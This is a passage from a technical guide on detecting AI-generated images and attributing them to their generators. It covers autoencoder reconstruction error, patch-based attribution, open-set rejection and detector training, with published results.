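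PRISM's main attraction is how little computation it needs. A laptop took 94 milliseconds to describe an image and less than a second to train the classifier. That makes it a sensible baseline for an office with a few generators and access to original files. It is a weaker choice for detection. On DeepGuardDB it separated real from generated images with 81.62% accuracy, compared with 99.87% for the method from DeepGuardDB's creators.

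### Passing an image through an autoencoder

Residuals and spectra require many samples from a generator before the analyst can recognise its pattern. Reconstruction error requires a copy of the generator's autoencoder instead. The program encodes the image x, decodes the result and measures the distance d between the two versions:

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x))),

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. As in Pandey's test, a small Δ suggests that the image came out of this decoder in the first place.

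A toy autoencoder shows why. It stores the average of each pair of pixels, and its decoder writes that average twice.

| Row of pixels | Before | After | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 100, 104, 90, 98 | 102, 102, 94, 94 | 3 |
| Output of this decoder | 102, 102, 94, 94 | 102, 102, 94, 94 | 0 |
| Output of a slightly different decoder | 103, 101, 95, 93 | 102, 102, 94, 94 | 1 |
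| Output of this decoder, cropped by one pixel | 102, 94, 94, 88 | 98, 98, 91, 91 | 3.5 |

The decoder can only produce rows made of equal pairs. A generated row already has that form, but a row from a photograph loses detail when it is made to fit. Real autoencoders are far more flexible, and a second pass always changes the image slightly, but they too can produce only a small part of all possible images. The third row of the table shows why the method needs the right decoder. The last row shows the effect of a crop that breaks up the pairs, which is why Pandey cuts test images only along the autoencoder's eight-pixel grid.

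*AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) turned this idea into a detector that needs no training. It measures d with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two versions, because plain pixel differences worked much less well. The test used 1,000 real images and 1,000 from each of seven generators. The table gives the average precision for four of the generators. Average precision measures how well the detector ranks generated images ahead of real ones. With equal numbers of both, guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

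| Generator | Autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1 | Autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2 | Autoencoder of Kandinsky 2.1 | Smallest error of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.991 | 0.722 | 0.552 | 0.978 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.623 | 0.994 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Midjourney 5 | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.882 | 0.997 |

An analyst rarely knows which autoencoder to use, so Ricker and colleagues try all of them and keep the smallest error. This lowers accuracy only slightly. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real images, they detected at least 96% of the images from every generator. The autoencoder with the smallest error also helps identify the model that made the image, although it can't distinguish Stable Diffusion 1.1 from 1.5, which use the same autoencoder. Midjourney has not published its autoencoder, but Stable Diffusion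 2's was the best match for more than 99% of the Midjourney images, which suggests that the two autoencoders are closely related.

Mapping the error across a picture can also reveal which parts were generated. Ricker and colleagues replaced rectangles in real photographs with generated content, and those areas stood out because they changed less than their surroundings. The contrast was clearest in detailed areas. A clear sky or a blank wall changes little even in a real photograph, so a low error there doesn't show that the area was generated, and the method works poorly on simple images such as logos.

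Later results are less encouraging. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, rebuilt the method with a single Stable Diffusion autoencoder. Replacing only the network inside LPIPS raised the overall AUC from 0.740 to 0.825. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which should have been the easiest, reached only 0.807 with the better network, compared with 0.983 for GLIDE. One likely reason is that the autoencoder had a retrained decoder rather than the one Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. In one of Pandey's examples, an image from Stable Diffusion XL changed three times as much under version 0.9 of the autoencoder as under version 1.0, which had produced it.

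Resizing can raise or lower the score. When Zhou and Wang scaled every image to 512 pixels first, the AUC for Midjourney fell from 0.989 to 0.834, while that for BigGAN rose from 0.528 to 0.911. BigGAN has no autoencoder of this kind, so there was no matching trace to find. Its images are small, and enlarging smooths them, which is probably why the autoencoder changed them so little. Compression had a milder effect. With real and generated images in the same file format, it lowered the overall AUC from 0.835 to 0.790 at JPEG quality 70 and to 0.775 at quality 50.

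Smoothness is also the usual cause of false alarms here, as the JPEG grid is in a spectrum. A blurred photograph has already lost the detail that the autoencoder would have removed, so the autoencoder changes it little and it looks generated. Pandey trained a detector on real photographs and their autoencoder copies, and had to include blurred photographs labelled as real. Without them, the detector wrongly flagged between 13% and 40% of degraded photographs. Even with them, a mild blur, or one resize followed by saving as a JPEG, reduced the detector's performance by 19 to 27 percentage points.

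*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) lists a score of exactly 50.0 for AEROBLADE on each of ten generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to FLUX.2 and GPT Image 2. Ricker and colleagues detected Stable Diffusion 2.1 almost perfectly, so these identical scores seem to come from a threshold that put every image on the same side rather than from a missing signal. For the newest generators, however, the signal may also be missing. OpenAI has not published a decoder for GPT Image 2, and HiDream-O1, also on the list, does not have one. Reconstruction error is therefore most useful for open generators, and the analyst should save the exact version of each generator's autoencoder when adding the generator to the collection.

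### Defining a fingerprint formally

All of these methods measure a fingerprint without quite defining it. Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, in *ManiFPT*, offer a definition that does not depend on a particular measurement. They start from the set of all realistic images, M, which they call the data manifold. For a generated image x, let x* be the closest image in M. The artefact is the difference between them, and the fingerprint of a generator G is the set of artefacts from every image it can produce:

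a(x) = x − x*

F_G = { a(x) : x is an image that G can produce }

Averaging is a special case of this scheme. The smoothed image stands in for x*, the residual for the artefact, and a single average for the whole set. Replacing the set with its average can lose a lot of information. If a generator makes a certain pixel 4 levels too bright in half its images and 4 levels too dark in the rest, the average is zero and the fingerprint seems to be absent. Under the new definition the fingerprint is still there, because the set contains both +4 and −4. The definition also covers errors that move with the content, such as mismatched eyes, which averaging blurs away.

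Nobody has the set of all realistic images, so Song and colleagues use the generator's training photographs instead and take the nearest one as x*. The nearest real portrait to a generated face will usually show a different person, so the computed "artefact" includes differences in hair and pose that are not flaws. Song and colleagues reduce this problem by also measuring distance in the frequency spectrum or in the features of an image-recognition network. For a closed service, the training photographs are unavailable, so an analyst would have to substitute a collection of similar ones.

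The approach improved attribution in their tests. They trained a network on the artefacts of GANs, diffusion models and two other families of generator, using four groups of models that had each been trained on the same photographs. The best version for each group identified the right source for 65 to 75% of images, compared with 57 to 62% for a method based on the power spectrum. It beat the strongest competing method in each group by 1.9 to 11.6 percentage points, with the smallest lead on the more detailed faces. Most of the generators were older research models that take no text prompt, so these results are weak evidence of how well the approach would work on current services.

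When Song and colleagues grouped the artefacts by similarity, the groups matched the type of enlarging layer and the training objective more closely than they matched other design choices. The link to the enlarging layer agrees with the derivation of spectral copies, but the link to the training objective shows that enlargement is not the only source of a fingerprint.

The definition leaves out visual habits. If a generator draws warm backgrounds far too often, but each picture could be a real photograph, every artefact is zero and so is the fingerprint. The definition also allows two generators to have the same fingerprint, although attribution depends on their fingerprints being different. Artefacts that cancel out in an averaged residual cannot be recovered from it, so an analyst building a catalogue should keep the original sample images as well as the measurements.

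## Identifying which generator made an image

Related generators can leave almost the same fingerprint, which limits how precisely anyone can identify a source. Closed-set attribution assumes that an image came from one of the generators in the collection, so the classifier only has to pick the likeliest. In open-set attribution, the source may be a generator outside the collection, so the classifier also needs an "unknown" option. Casework is nearly always open-set, but most published scores come from closed-set tests.

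*DE-FAKE* (2022), an early study of attribution for text-to-image models, reported that different models leave unique fingerprints. The most accurate method on large sets of recent generators is now Raw-Patch Attribution, which Livne and colleagues published in August 2026.

### Votes from small patches

Raw-Patch Attribution cuts an image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels and classifies each one separately. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 256 patches. A small network filters each patch in three steps, summarises the result in 1,024 numbers, and turns these into one score per candidate generator. The program then averages the scores over all patches:

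s(k) = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(k),

where ℓᵢ(k) is the score of generator k for patch i. The weights wᵢ are equal unless patches overlap at the edge of the image. The generator with the highest s(k) is the answer. Because the network never receives more than one patch at a time, it can learn little about a picture's subject or composition.

On the 25 generators of DRAGON, the method identified the right source for 98.9% of images, compared with 4% for guessing. On 27 generators from OpenFake, including several closed services, it was right for 95.0%. About 85% of the errors in both tests were confusions between models in the same family, such as two fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), or between versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion.

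Much of this accuracy comes from the number of patches that vote. A single patch correctly identified the generator for 91.9% of DRAGON images, and 16 patches did so for 98.2%. In a smaller experiment with 75 training images per generator, a network that took the whole image as one patch reached only 51.7%, compared with 98.6% for 64-pixel patches. Small patches also provide more training examples, which probably explains part of the gap.

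Livne and colleagues ran four other methods on the same images. DE-FAKE came second, with 62.0% on DRAGON and 57.3% on OpenFake, although it also receives the prompt. The other three scored between 8.6% and 52.1% on DRAGON. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it learned its features from these same generators. The three lower-scoring methods reused features learned elsewhere, and two of them are meant for cases with only a few samples per generator.

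To prepare the method for images from the web, the researchers trained a second network on additional copies that they had compressed, blurred or resized. On clean images it was nearly as accurate as the first, at 98.0%. Its accuracy fell gradually as the alterations became stronger, and heavy blur lowered it most. But each test image had only one alteration, whereas a picture that has passed through two platforms may have several.

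### Where the network finds the fingerprint

Two experiments tested what the first network relies on. In one, Livne and colleagues filtered out half of each test image's frequency range. Accuracy was still 46.1% without the lower half, which contains most of the visible content, but fell to 13.8% without the upper half, which contains the finest detail.

The other experiment moved fine detail from one image to another. The researchers took the coarse content of a host picture and added the fine detail of a donor image from a known generator:

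x = L(host) + α · H(donor)

L keeps patterns that take more than four pixels to repeat, H keeps the finer ones, and α sets the strength of the transplant. The hosts were real photographs, flat grey fields and images from other generators. As α rose, the network increasingly identified the donor as the source. The effect was weaker but still present when the researchers cut the donor's detail into blocks of eight pixels and shuffled them. The fingerprint this network uses is therefore mostly a fine local texture whose position in the image matters little. The result also suggests a way to make the network attribute an image to the wrong generator, by adding that generator's texture to the image. The researchers did not test the method against deliberate attacks.

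An earlier study seems to contradict this. Xu, Zhang and Shi (2024), in *Detecting Image Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models in RGB and Beyond*, trained a classifier on images from 12 generators and on real photographs. It reached about 90% accuracy, or 91% when it also received the prompts. They then disturbed the fine detail by blurring, smoothing while preserving edges, adding noise, or partly regenerating every image with SDXL. Accuracy fell only slightly each time.

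The difference is probably due mainly to training. Xu and colleagues trained a new classifier on each set of altered images, so it could learn to use whatever traces remained. Livne and colleagues trained a network only on intact images, then filtered the test images. Their second network, trained partly on altered copies, behaved much more like Xu's classifiers and still reached 83.3% without the upper half of the frequency range. Generators evidently leave traces at several scales, and a network trained on intact images relies on the finest because they are the easiest to use.

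The classifiers also received different inputs. Xu's received the whole image and could use its composition, which a 64-pixel patch hides. When Xu and colleagues trained their classifier on images generated from captions of everyday photographs and tested it on images from imaginative prompts, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 69.2%, so it depended partly on content. Given only the prompt and a map of which objects were where, a classifier still identified the generator 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing.

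Texture was still the best clue in their study. A Gram matrix captures texture by recording which visual features tend to occur together in an image, but not where. A classifier trained on these matrices reached 92.8%, slightly more than the one trained on ordinary pixels, and it confused Midjourney 5.2 with Midjourney 6 less often.

Editing a small part of an image can make its generator much harder to identify. When SDXL repainted at most 15% of each image, the accuracy of Xu's best classifier fell from 91.0% to 65.0%. Photoshop's generative fill, applied to the same areas, reduced it only to 88.2%. Xu and colleagues suspect the SDXL edits made the images look like SDXL's own output. The areas outside the edits may also have changed, as they did in the *DiffusionPrint* tests.

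### Why scores range from 0.45 to 99%

Attribution looks much harder on MS COCOAI, the caption-matched collection from January 2026. Roy and colleagues' baseline, a standard network that classifies an image's Fourier transform, scored only 0.449. The best of ten teams in a competition on the same data did little better, scoring 0.4986 (Roy, Imanpour and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the Counter Turing Test*).

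These scores are macro F1, not accuracy. For each generator, F1 combines precision P (the share of images attributed to it that it really made) and recall R (the share of its images that the classifier found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each generator. When every generator has the same number of images, macro F1 is often close to accuracy, and random guessing among five generators scores about 0.2 on either metric. The difference in metric is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

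Matched captions can't explain the baseline's weakness either, because DRAGON also gives every generator the same prompts. MS COCOAI has 42,000 training images from six sources, several times as many per source as the 750 that Livne and colleagues used, so a shortage of data can't explain it. The choice of input explains part of it. When Livne and colleagues replaced pixels with a frequency representation in a small DRAGON test, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 70.9%. But several of the competing teams used ordinary pixels.

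The top seven teams used very different methods, yet all scored between 0.48 and 0.50, which suggests that the test images limited the scores. A test set full of the dataset's noisy and compressed copies would be much harder. However, the originals alone account for the published total of 96,000 images, so the test set could include altered copies only if they replaced originals. Running Raw-Patch Attribution on the original files would show whether the method or the data is responsible for the scores.

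The high scores may also be inflated, because DRAGON uses one configuration per generator, so a classifier can learn the usual number of steps or the sampling method along with the model. Xu and colleagues showed that such settings leave traces. A classifier distinguished ten step counts of SDXL with 56.6% accuracy (chance is 10%) and eight sampling methods of Stable Diffusion with 20.2% (chance is 12.5%). These traces are much weaker than the differences between most generators, and Peng and colleagues' classifier still recognised FLUX.2 after changes to steps and guidance. The fixed settings therefore probably inflate the scores only a little, but nobody has tested this across a large set of generators.

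Seeds are a greater danger because a classifier can recognise them from the images. With ten fixed seeds, a classifier identified the correct one at least 98.8% of the time. If a collection reuses a few seeds for one generator and different ones for another, a classifier can learn the seeds instead of the generators' fingerprints. Using a new seed for every image prevents this.

Detectors trained on GenImage were misled because they used file formats as a shortcut. File formats could also inflate the scores on OpenFake, but less so on DRAGON, because its generated images are all PNGs.

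Livne and colleagues tested whether filters learned on one collection transfer to another. They kept the filters learned on OpenFake, refitted only the last layer on DRAGON's generators, and reached 96.6%. Transferring from DRAGON to OpenFake gave 86.8%. This shows that the filters are useful beyond one collection, but the refitted layer could also have learned the new collection's settings and file quirks. A stricter test would use images made with other settings and saved in another format, without any refitting.

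### Sources outside the collection

Like Peng and colleagues' classifier, Raw-Patch Attribution assigns even a real photograph to one of the generators it was trained on. To allow an "unknown" result, Livne and colleagues converted the averaged scores into probabilities and rejected any image whose highest probability fell below a threshold. They trained on 17 OpenFake generators, held back the other ten, and repeated this with five random selections. The threshold accepted 95% of the images from known generators.

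| Generator held back | Images correctly rejected (%) |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96 |
| GPT Image 1 | 77 |
| Midjourney 7 | 69 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 49 |
| SDXL | 41 |
| Juggernaut XL (fine-tuned SDXL) | 18 |
| Grok 2 | 13 |
| DALL·E 3 | 3 |
| Midjourney 6 | 3 |

Averaged over all held-back generators and selections, the system rejects 52% of images from generators it has never seen. If it received 100 images from generators it knows and 100 from others, it would accept about 95 of the first group and 48 of the second, so a third of the images it attributed would come from an unknown generator. This rejection rate is too low for a system that works unsupervised, although the researchers call it reliable.

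Most failures involve an unfamiliar generator that is related to a known one. When the known set contains SDXL or one of its derivatives, an unfamiliar fine-tuned version of SDXL looks like one of the known models. The network also failed on Midjourney 6 when Midjourney 7 was among the known generators. However, it confidently attributed most images from DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 to known generators even though neither had such a relative in the collection, so an analyst can't assume that only close relatives will be misattributed.

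The same resemblance can help to place an unfamiliar generator. Livne and colleagues averaged the network's 1,024 summary numbers over each generator's images, then had a program build a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar generators, with no information about their ancestry. The five SDXL variants formed one group. Seven of the eight FLUX relatives, all but Flux 1.1 Pro, formed another, including a HiDream model that uses FLUX's autoencoder. When they redrew the sample of images 1,000 times, 21 of the tree's 26 internal branches reappeared at least 95% of the time. It is therefore often safer to attribute an image to a family than to one version.

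Grouping also works on single images whose generators have not yet been named. For the ten held-back generators, the program found between five and nine groups, depending on the selection. On average, 93% of images were in a group dominated by their own generator. Most errors put related generators in the same group, so two suspicious accounts whose images are grouped together may be using different versions of one model.

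### Adding a generator from a few images

New generators can be enrolled without retraining the whole network. Livne and colleagues took a network trained on 17 generators, kept its filters fixed, and refitted only the last layer for all 27, which took about two minutes. The refitted network correctly attributed 85.1% of images from the ten new generators, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. Its overall accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 95.0% for a network trained on all 27 from the start.

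This experiment used the full training set for each new generator. With ten labelled images per class, refitting reached about 72% accuracy on nine classes from GenImage. With one image per class, it reached about 50%, compared with 11% for guessing. Most mistakes were among Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong. Ten images are enough to suggest a likely generator, but not to identify the version.

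Retrieval does not need a fixed list of classes. The analyst stores a few images from each generator, and a program finds the stored image most similar to the new one. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes LIDA, a retrieval method that compares only the faintest variation in colour. LIDA replaces each red, green and blue value with 0 if the value is divisible by 8 and with 255 otherwise. This discards most of the visible content and leaves a noise-like pattern.

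LIDA first learns from such patterns in real photographs and then adapts briefly to the stored images. With ten images per class, it was right 54.0% of the time on the GenImage classes, no better than with five. It correctly identified 98.5% of BigGAN's images but only 23.6% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's and 13.1% of Wukong's. In the test by Livne and colleagues, its accuracy was 24.0% on DRAGON, which contains many related models. One advantage is that an analyst can show a colleague the stored image behind the answer.

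Other methods train the features so that images from the same generator lie close together and images from different generators lie far apart. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (Álvarez Urueña, Huertas Tato and Camacho, 2025) combines such features with a vote among the nearest stored examples, using 150 images per class, and reports better open-set attribution than earlier methods.

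In *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 45 generators to train and test few-shot methods on sources not in the training set. They left out fine-tuned versions to avoid noise from changes they consider trivial. This makes sense for studying differences in design, but it removes the cases in which attribution most often fails.

### Testing one candidate through its autoencoder

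An analyst can also use reconstruction error to test a single candidate generator, but the error is low for any plain image. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AEDR*, therefore pass the image x through the autoencoder twice, giving x* and then x**, and compare the two changes:

t = L(x*, x) / L(x**, x*),

where L is the mean squared difference between the pixels of two images. An image from the right generator already has a form that the decoder can produce, so both passes change it by similar amounts and t is close to 1. Any other image changes a lot on the first pass and much less on the second. If the changes are 6 and 2, for example, t is 3. The method also multiplies t by a measure of how uniform the image is, since the ratio varies with texture. It sets the threshold using 500 images from the candidate generator.

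In tests on pairs of generators, AEDR was usually more than 95% accurate, but its accuracy was 87.8% with FLUX.1 as the candidate and SDXL as the alternative. On the same kind of test, Raw-Patch Attribution averaged 99.5% and AEDR 95.1%, but Raw-Patch Attribution needed labelled training images from all eight generators. AEDR needs only the candidate's autoencoder and sample images, so it suits checking whether an image could have come from a particular generator, such as SDXL.

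A year later, the same team found that simple editing defeats this method. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement, SpCon, which compares the two changes separately in 16 frequency bands of each colour channel instead of reducing them to one ratio. The table gives the average AUC over seven generators for the version of SpCon that also has 100 reference images from each competing source.

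| Alteration | AEDR | SpCon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.873 | 0.981 |
| Resized to 7/8 of each side | 0.602 | 0.989 |
| Cropped to 7/8 of each side | 0.616 | 0.933 |
| Mirrored | 0.603 | 0.948 |
| Cropped to 5/8 of each side | 0.509 | 0.754 |

SpCon picked the right one of the seven generators for 87.2% of images that had gone through Telegram, WeChat or Facebook. Its AUC fell from 0.984 after one edit to 0.863 after two and 0.643 after three, so combined edits remain a problem. Neither method can reliably separate generators that share an autoencoder, as many SDXL derivatives do, and Ricker and colleagues' detector has the same limitation.

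### Learning from unlabelled images

An office may have thousands of web pictures of unknown origin. In *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) used such pictures to improve a test for images from one generator, DALL·E 3. They began with 200 DALL·E 3 images and 67 from each of three versions of Stable Diffusion and its relatives. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups using features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

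They then retrained the classifier to treat every unlabelled picture as "not DALL·E 3", although some did come from it. To keep the classifier from rejecting everything, they allowed its error on the labelled images to at most double. The average AUC rose from 0.904 to 0.927 for Midjourney, Firefly and SDXL, the sources the classifier had most often confused with DALL·E 3.

The gain is small. All three generators were also in the unlabelled mixture, so these figures don't measure how well the method works on a generator released later. The method also only tests whether the target generator made the image, which suits a provider checking for its own output better than an analyst with dozens of candidate generators.

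### From patch votes to an answer

Suppose a detector has already flagged three pictures as generated, and an analyst wants to know their source. To keep the arithmetic short, this invented example uses four candidates and four patches. The scores for picture A are:

| Patch | SDXL | Juggernaut XL | FLUX.1-dev | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
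| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Patch 2 favours SDXL, but the average favours Juggernaut XL. The program turns the averages into probabilities with

p(k) = e^s(k) / Σ e^s(j),

where the sum runs over all candidates. Juggernaut XL gets 403.4 / 429.0, or 94%. The analyst has set the threshold at 80%, the value that accepts 95% of test images from known generators.

The analyst also adds up the probabilities within each family. If no single generator reaches 80% but a family does, the analyst reports the image as "related to" that family. Livne and colleagues did not test this step, so the office would have to check it on generators held back from training.

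| Picture | SDXL | Juggernaut XL | FLUX.1-dev | Imagen 4 | SDXL family | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 94% | 1% | 1% | 99% | Known: Juggernaut XL |
| B | 58% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 96% | Related to SDXL |
| C | 27% | 18% | 36% | 20% | 44% | Unknown |

The analyst should report the source of picture A as "Juggernaut XL or a close relative", because an SDXL derivative that this office has never collected could easily pass for Juggernaut XL. In the rejection test, the network attributed 82% of Juggernaut XL's images to other generators when Juggernaut XL was missing from the collection. If the file seems unedited, the analyst should also check it against SDXL's autoencoder. A match would support the SDXL family but could not identify the version. For picture C, the analyst keeps the network's 1,024 summary numbers to group later images from the same unknown source with it.

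## Training and testing a detector for generated images

An attribution network can attribute even a genuine photograph to a generator, so an analyst first needs a detector to check whether an image is generated. The analyst can train both on the same catalogued samples, but for the detector the photographs matter as much as the generated images.

### From samples to a score

The analyst labels every photograph 0 and every generated image 1. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features f, and a final layer converts these into the probability that the image is generated:

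p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·f + b))

Here w is a list of weights and b a constant. The training program adjusts them, and often the rest of the network too, to reduce the average loss

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is the label. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a generated image but 2.3 for a photograph, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights.

The catalogue also records which generator made each image, but a detector usually does better when trained without this information. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, put 36 generators in order of release, trained four networks on the older ones and tested them on the next four to appear. All four networks did worse when they were trained to identify the generator and their predictions were then merged into "real" or "generated". The AUC of a large CLIP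 network fell from 92.1 to 85.7 out of 100. An office should therefore train its detector and its attribution network separately.

The main choice is whether to have a network learn features from the fine detail of the catalogued images or to take them from a large network that has already learned to describe pictures in general.

### Learning low-level traces

Detectors of the first kind look for the traces that enlargement and decoding leave in the pixels, such as peaks in the spectrum or unusual relations between neighbouring pixels. These traces depend little on the subject of the picture. The networks are fairly small, and they can be almost perfect on original files from a familiar type of generator.

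Detectors often fail on images from a generator that leaves different traces from the one they were trained on. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* reports that a detector trained on Latent Diffusion images scored 100% on Midjourney and 99.7% on Stable Diffusion XL, but 50.1% on DALL·E 2 and 51.0% on Firefly. These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on generated images, so guessing would score about 50%. Resizing and compression cause further failures.

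### Adding a classifier to a pretrained encoder

The second approach starts with an encoder, a network trained on a huge collection of pictures to summarise an image as features. In the simplest version, called a linear probe, the analyst leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a final layer on top of it. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) did this with an encoder of about 7 billion parameters and only 2,000 reference images. Most of the computation went into extracting the features, which has to happen only once.

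CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, was long the usual pretrained network for detectors. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without captions. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) explains that such a network receives several altered versions of one picture, such as different crops, and learns to give similar outputs for all of them. The network also produces features for each small patch of the image. Captions rarely mention texture, so training on them may have done less to make CLIP retain such detail.

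Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared eight encoders while developing a detector called FOX (*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, 2026). They added the same classifier to each frozen encoder and tested on five generators that were not in the training data.

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Relate pictures to text | 88.1 |
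| SigLIP | Relate pictures to text | 86.5 |
| AIMv2 | Relate pictures to text | 85.6 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of a picture | 84.7 |
| I-JEPA | Predict the features of hidden parts | 71.9 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict the features of hidden parts of a video | 69.1 |
| DINOv2 | Give similar outputs for versions of one picture | 94.7 |
| DINOv3 | Give similar outputs for versions of one picture | 98.8 |

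DINOv3 is clearly the best starting point here, but it is hard to tell why, because the encoders also differ in their training data. DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ by four points even though they share the same basic approach.

An encoder that scores low with a linear probe may still contain the information a detector needs. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) examines an encoder called PE, which did worse than DINOv3 with a linear probe even though its features separated similar real and generated images more clearly. The paper proposes starting the final layer from text descriptions of the two classes instead of random weights.

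Analysts can also adapt the encoder slightly. A common method, LoRA, leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. The network then uses W + BA, and training changes only A and B. In FOX, this adds 3.15 million trainable parameters to an encoder with 307 million. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* reports an average AUC of 99.5 across generators for DINOv3 with LoRA, trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

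Too much adaptation can make an encoder worse on new generators, and ordinary validation images may not reveal this. Giakoumoglou and colleagues saved versions of their detector during training and tried several ways of choosing among them:

| Version | AUC on images from the training source | AUC on five new generators |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder left frozen | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| LoRA, last version | 99.9 | 97.6 |
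| LoRA, best on images from the training source | 99.9 | 95.0 |
| LoRA, best on a separate collection | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The differences in the second column can barely be predicted from the first. An office should therefore choose the final version of its detector using images from a different source, then test it on a third set, because the second set has already influenced the choice.

The finished FOX detector reached a mean AUC of 97.4 on 14 generators it had not seen in training, and its lowest AUC on any of them was 90.0. The second-best detector, with a mean of 93.7, also used the DINOv3 encoder and the same training images, so the encoder alone doesn't explain the result.

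After FOX's detector reaches a verdict, a separate language model can write an explanation from a prompt that includes the verdict. Because the explanation is written to fit the verdict, an analyst shouldn't count it as a second piece of evidence. Keeping detection and explanation separate also helps accuracy, since training them together lowered the mean AUC to 93.4.

With the second approach, the classifier can easily learn accidental differences in subject or style between the real and generated training images, because an encoder's features describe those too. Large encoders also need far more computing power than a small network that looks for pixel traces.

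### Training on regenerated copies

*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* introduces B-Free, a detector whose training images address the problem of subject and style. The researchers ran 51,517 photographs through the version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that repaints parts of pictures, without marking any area to repaint. The model encoded each photograph, ran its diffusion steps and decoded the result into a generated image of the same scene.

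They also had the model replace an object in each photograph, once with another of the same kind and once with something different. They then made a second version of all three images with the original background put back, giving six generated images per photograph, or about 309,000 in total.

A photograph and its regenerated copy have the same subject, composition and dimensions, so none of these predicts the label. An image generated from a caption matches the photograph less closely, because a caption such as "a dog on a beach" doesn't specify the breed, lighting or framing. Compression is harder to match, since regeneration can disturb the JPEG marks in a photograph. B-Free's training therefore includes random blurring and compression, and *DinoLizer* (2025) describes a later method that uses JPEG compression to make originals and copies match in this respect.

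The researchers trained the same network on different sets of generated images and averaged the results over seven generators and three social networks:

| Generated training images | AUC | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Made from captions of the photographs | 93.5 | 61.9 |
| Photographs passed through the autoencoder only | 94.6 | 80.7 |
| Regenerated copies | 94.7 | 81.4 |
| Plus objects replaced by the same kind | 98.0 | 92.2 |
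| Plus objects replaced by a different kind | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Plus scaling, noise and similar changes | 99.3 | 96.4 |

Replacing caption-based images with autoencoder copies raised the AUC by only about one point but raised accuracy by almost 19 points. The first detector already ranked images well, but its scores did not suit the fixed threshold of 0.5. These copies mainly made that threshold usable on unfamiliar images, which matters to an office that cannot adjust it for every new generator.

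The training images also raised the balanced accuracy of an existing CLIP-based detector from 65.0% to 83.2%. Another test used 1,400 copies of real and generated pictures that had gone viral. B-Free still classified about 92% of copies correctly when they were posted many days after the first post, while most of the other detectors stayed below 70%.

One result seems to conflict with the success of frozen encoders. When the researchers trained only the final layer on top of DINOv2, balanced accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 95.2% when they trained the whole network. They suspect that the encoder's last layer describes mostly content, which is the same in a photograph and its copy. FOX's frozen encoders may have done better because it uses features from the last four blocks and a much larger classifier. The training images also differed, and nobody has tested these possible causes separately.

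Regenerated copies are also limited because they contain the traces of only one generator. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) copied the same photographs with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and with SRGAN, a network that restores detail to degraded pictures. Detectors trained on the autoencoder copies did better on images from diffusion models, and those trained on the SRGAN copies did better on images from GANs. Training on both sets did not reliably combine these strengths.

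The mathematics of a training step suggests why. Let g_v and g_s be the directions in which the loss on each kind of copy rises fastest, λ the share of autoencoder copies and η the step size. One step on the mixture changes the loss on the autoencoder copies by approximately

ΔL_v ≈ −η [λ‖g_v‖² + (1 − λ) g_v·g_s].

The first term always lowers the loss, but the second raises it when the two directions conflict, making g_v·g_s negative. They conflicted in 14 of 50 measured batches, and the average cosine between them was only 0.015. The two kinds of copy therefore seem to push training in mostly unrelated directions, not opposite ones. Li and colleagues trained a separate detector on each kind and then learned how to combine them.

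### Partly edited pictures

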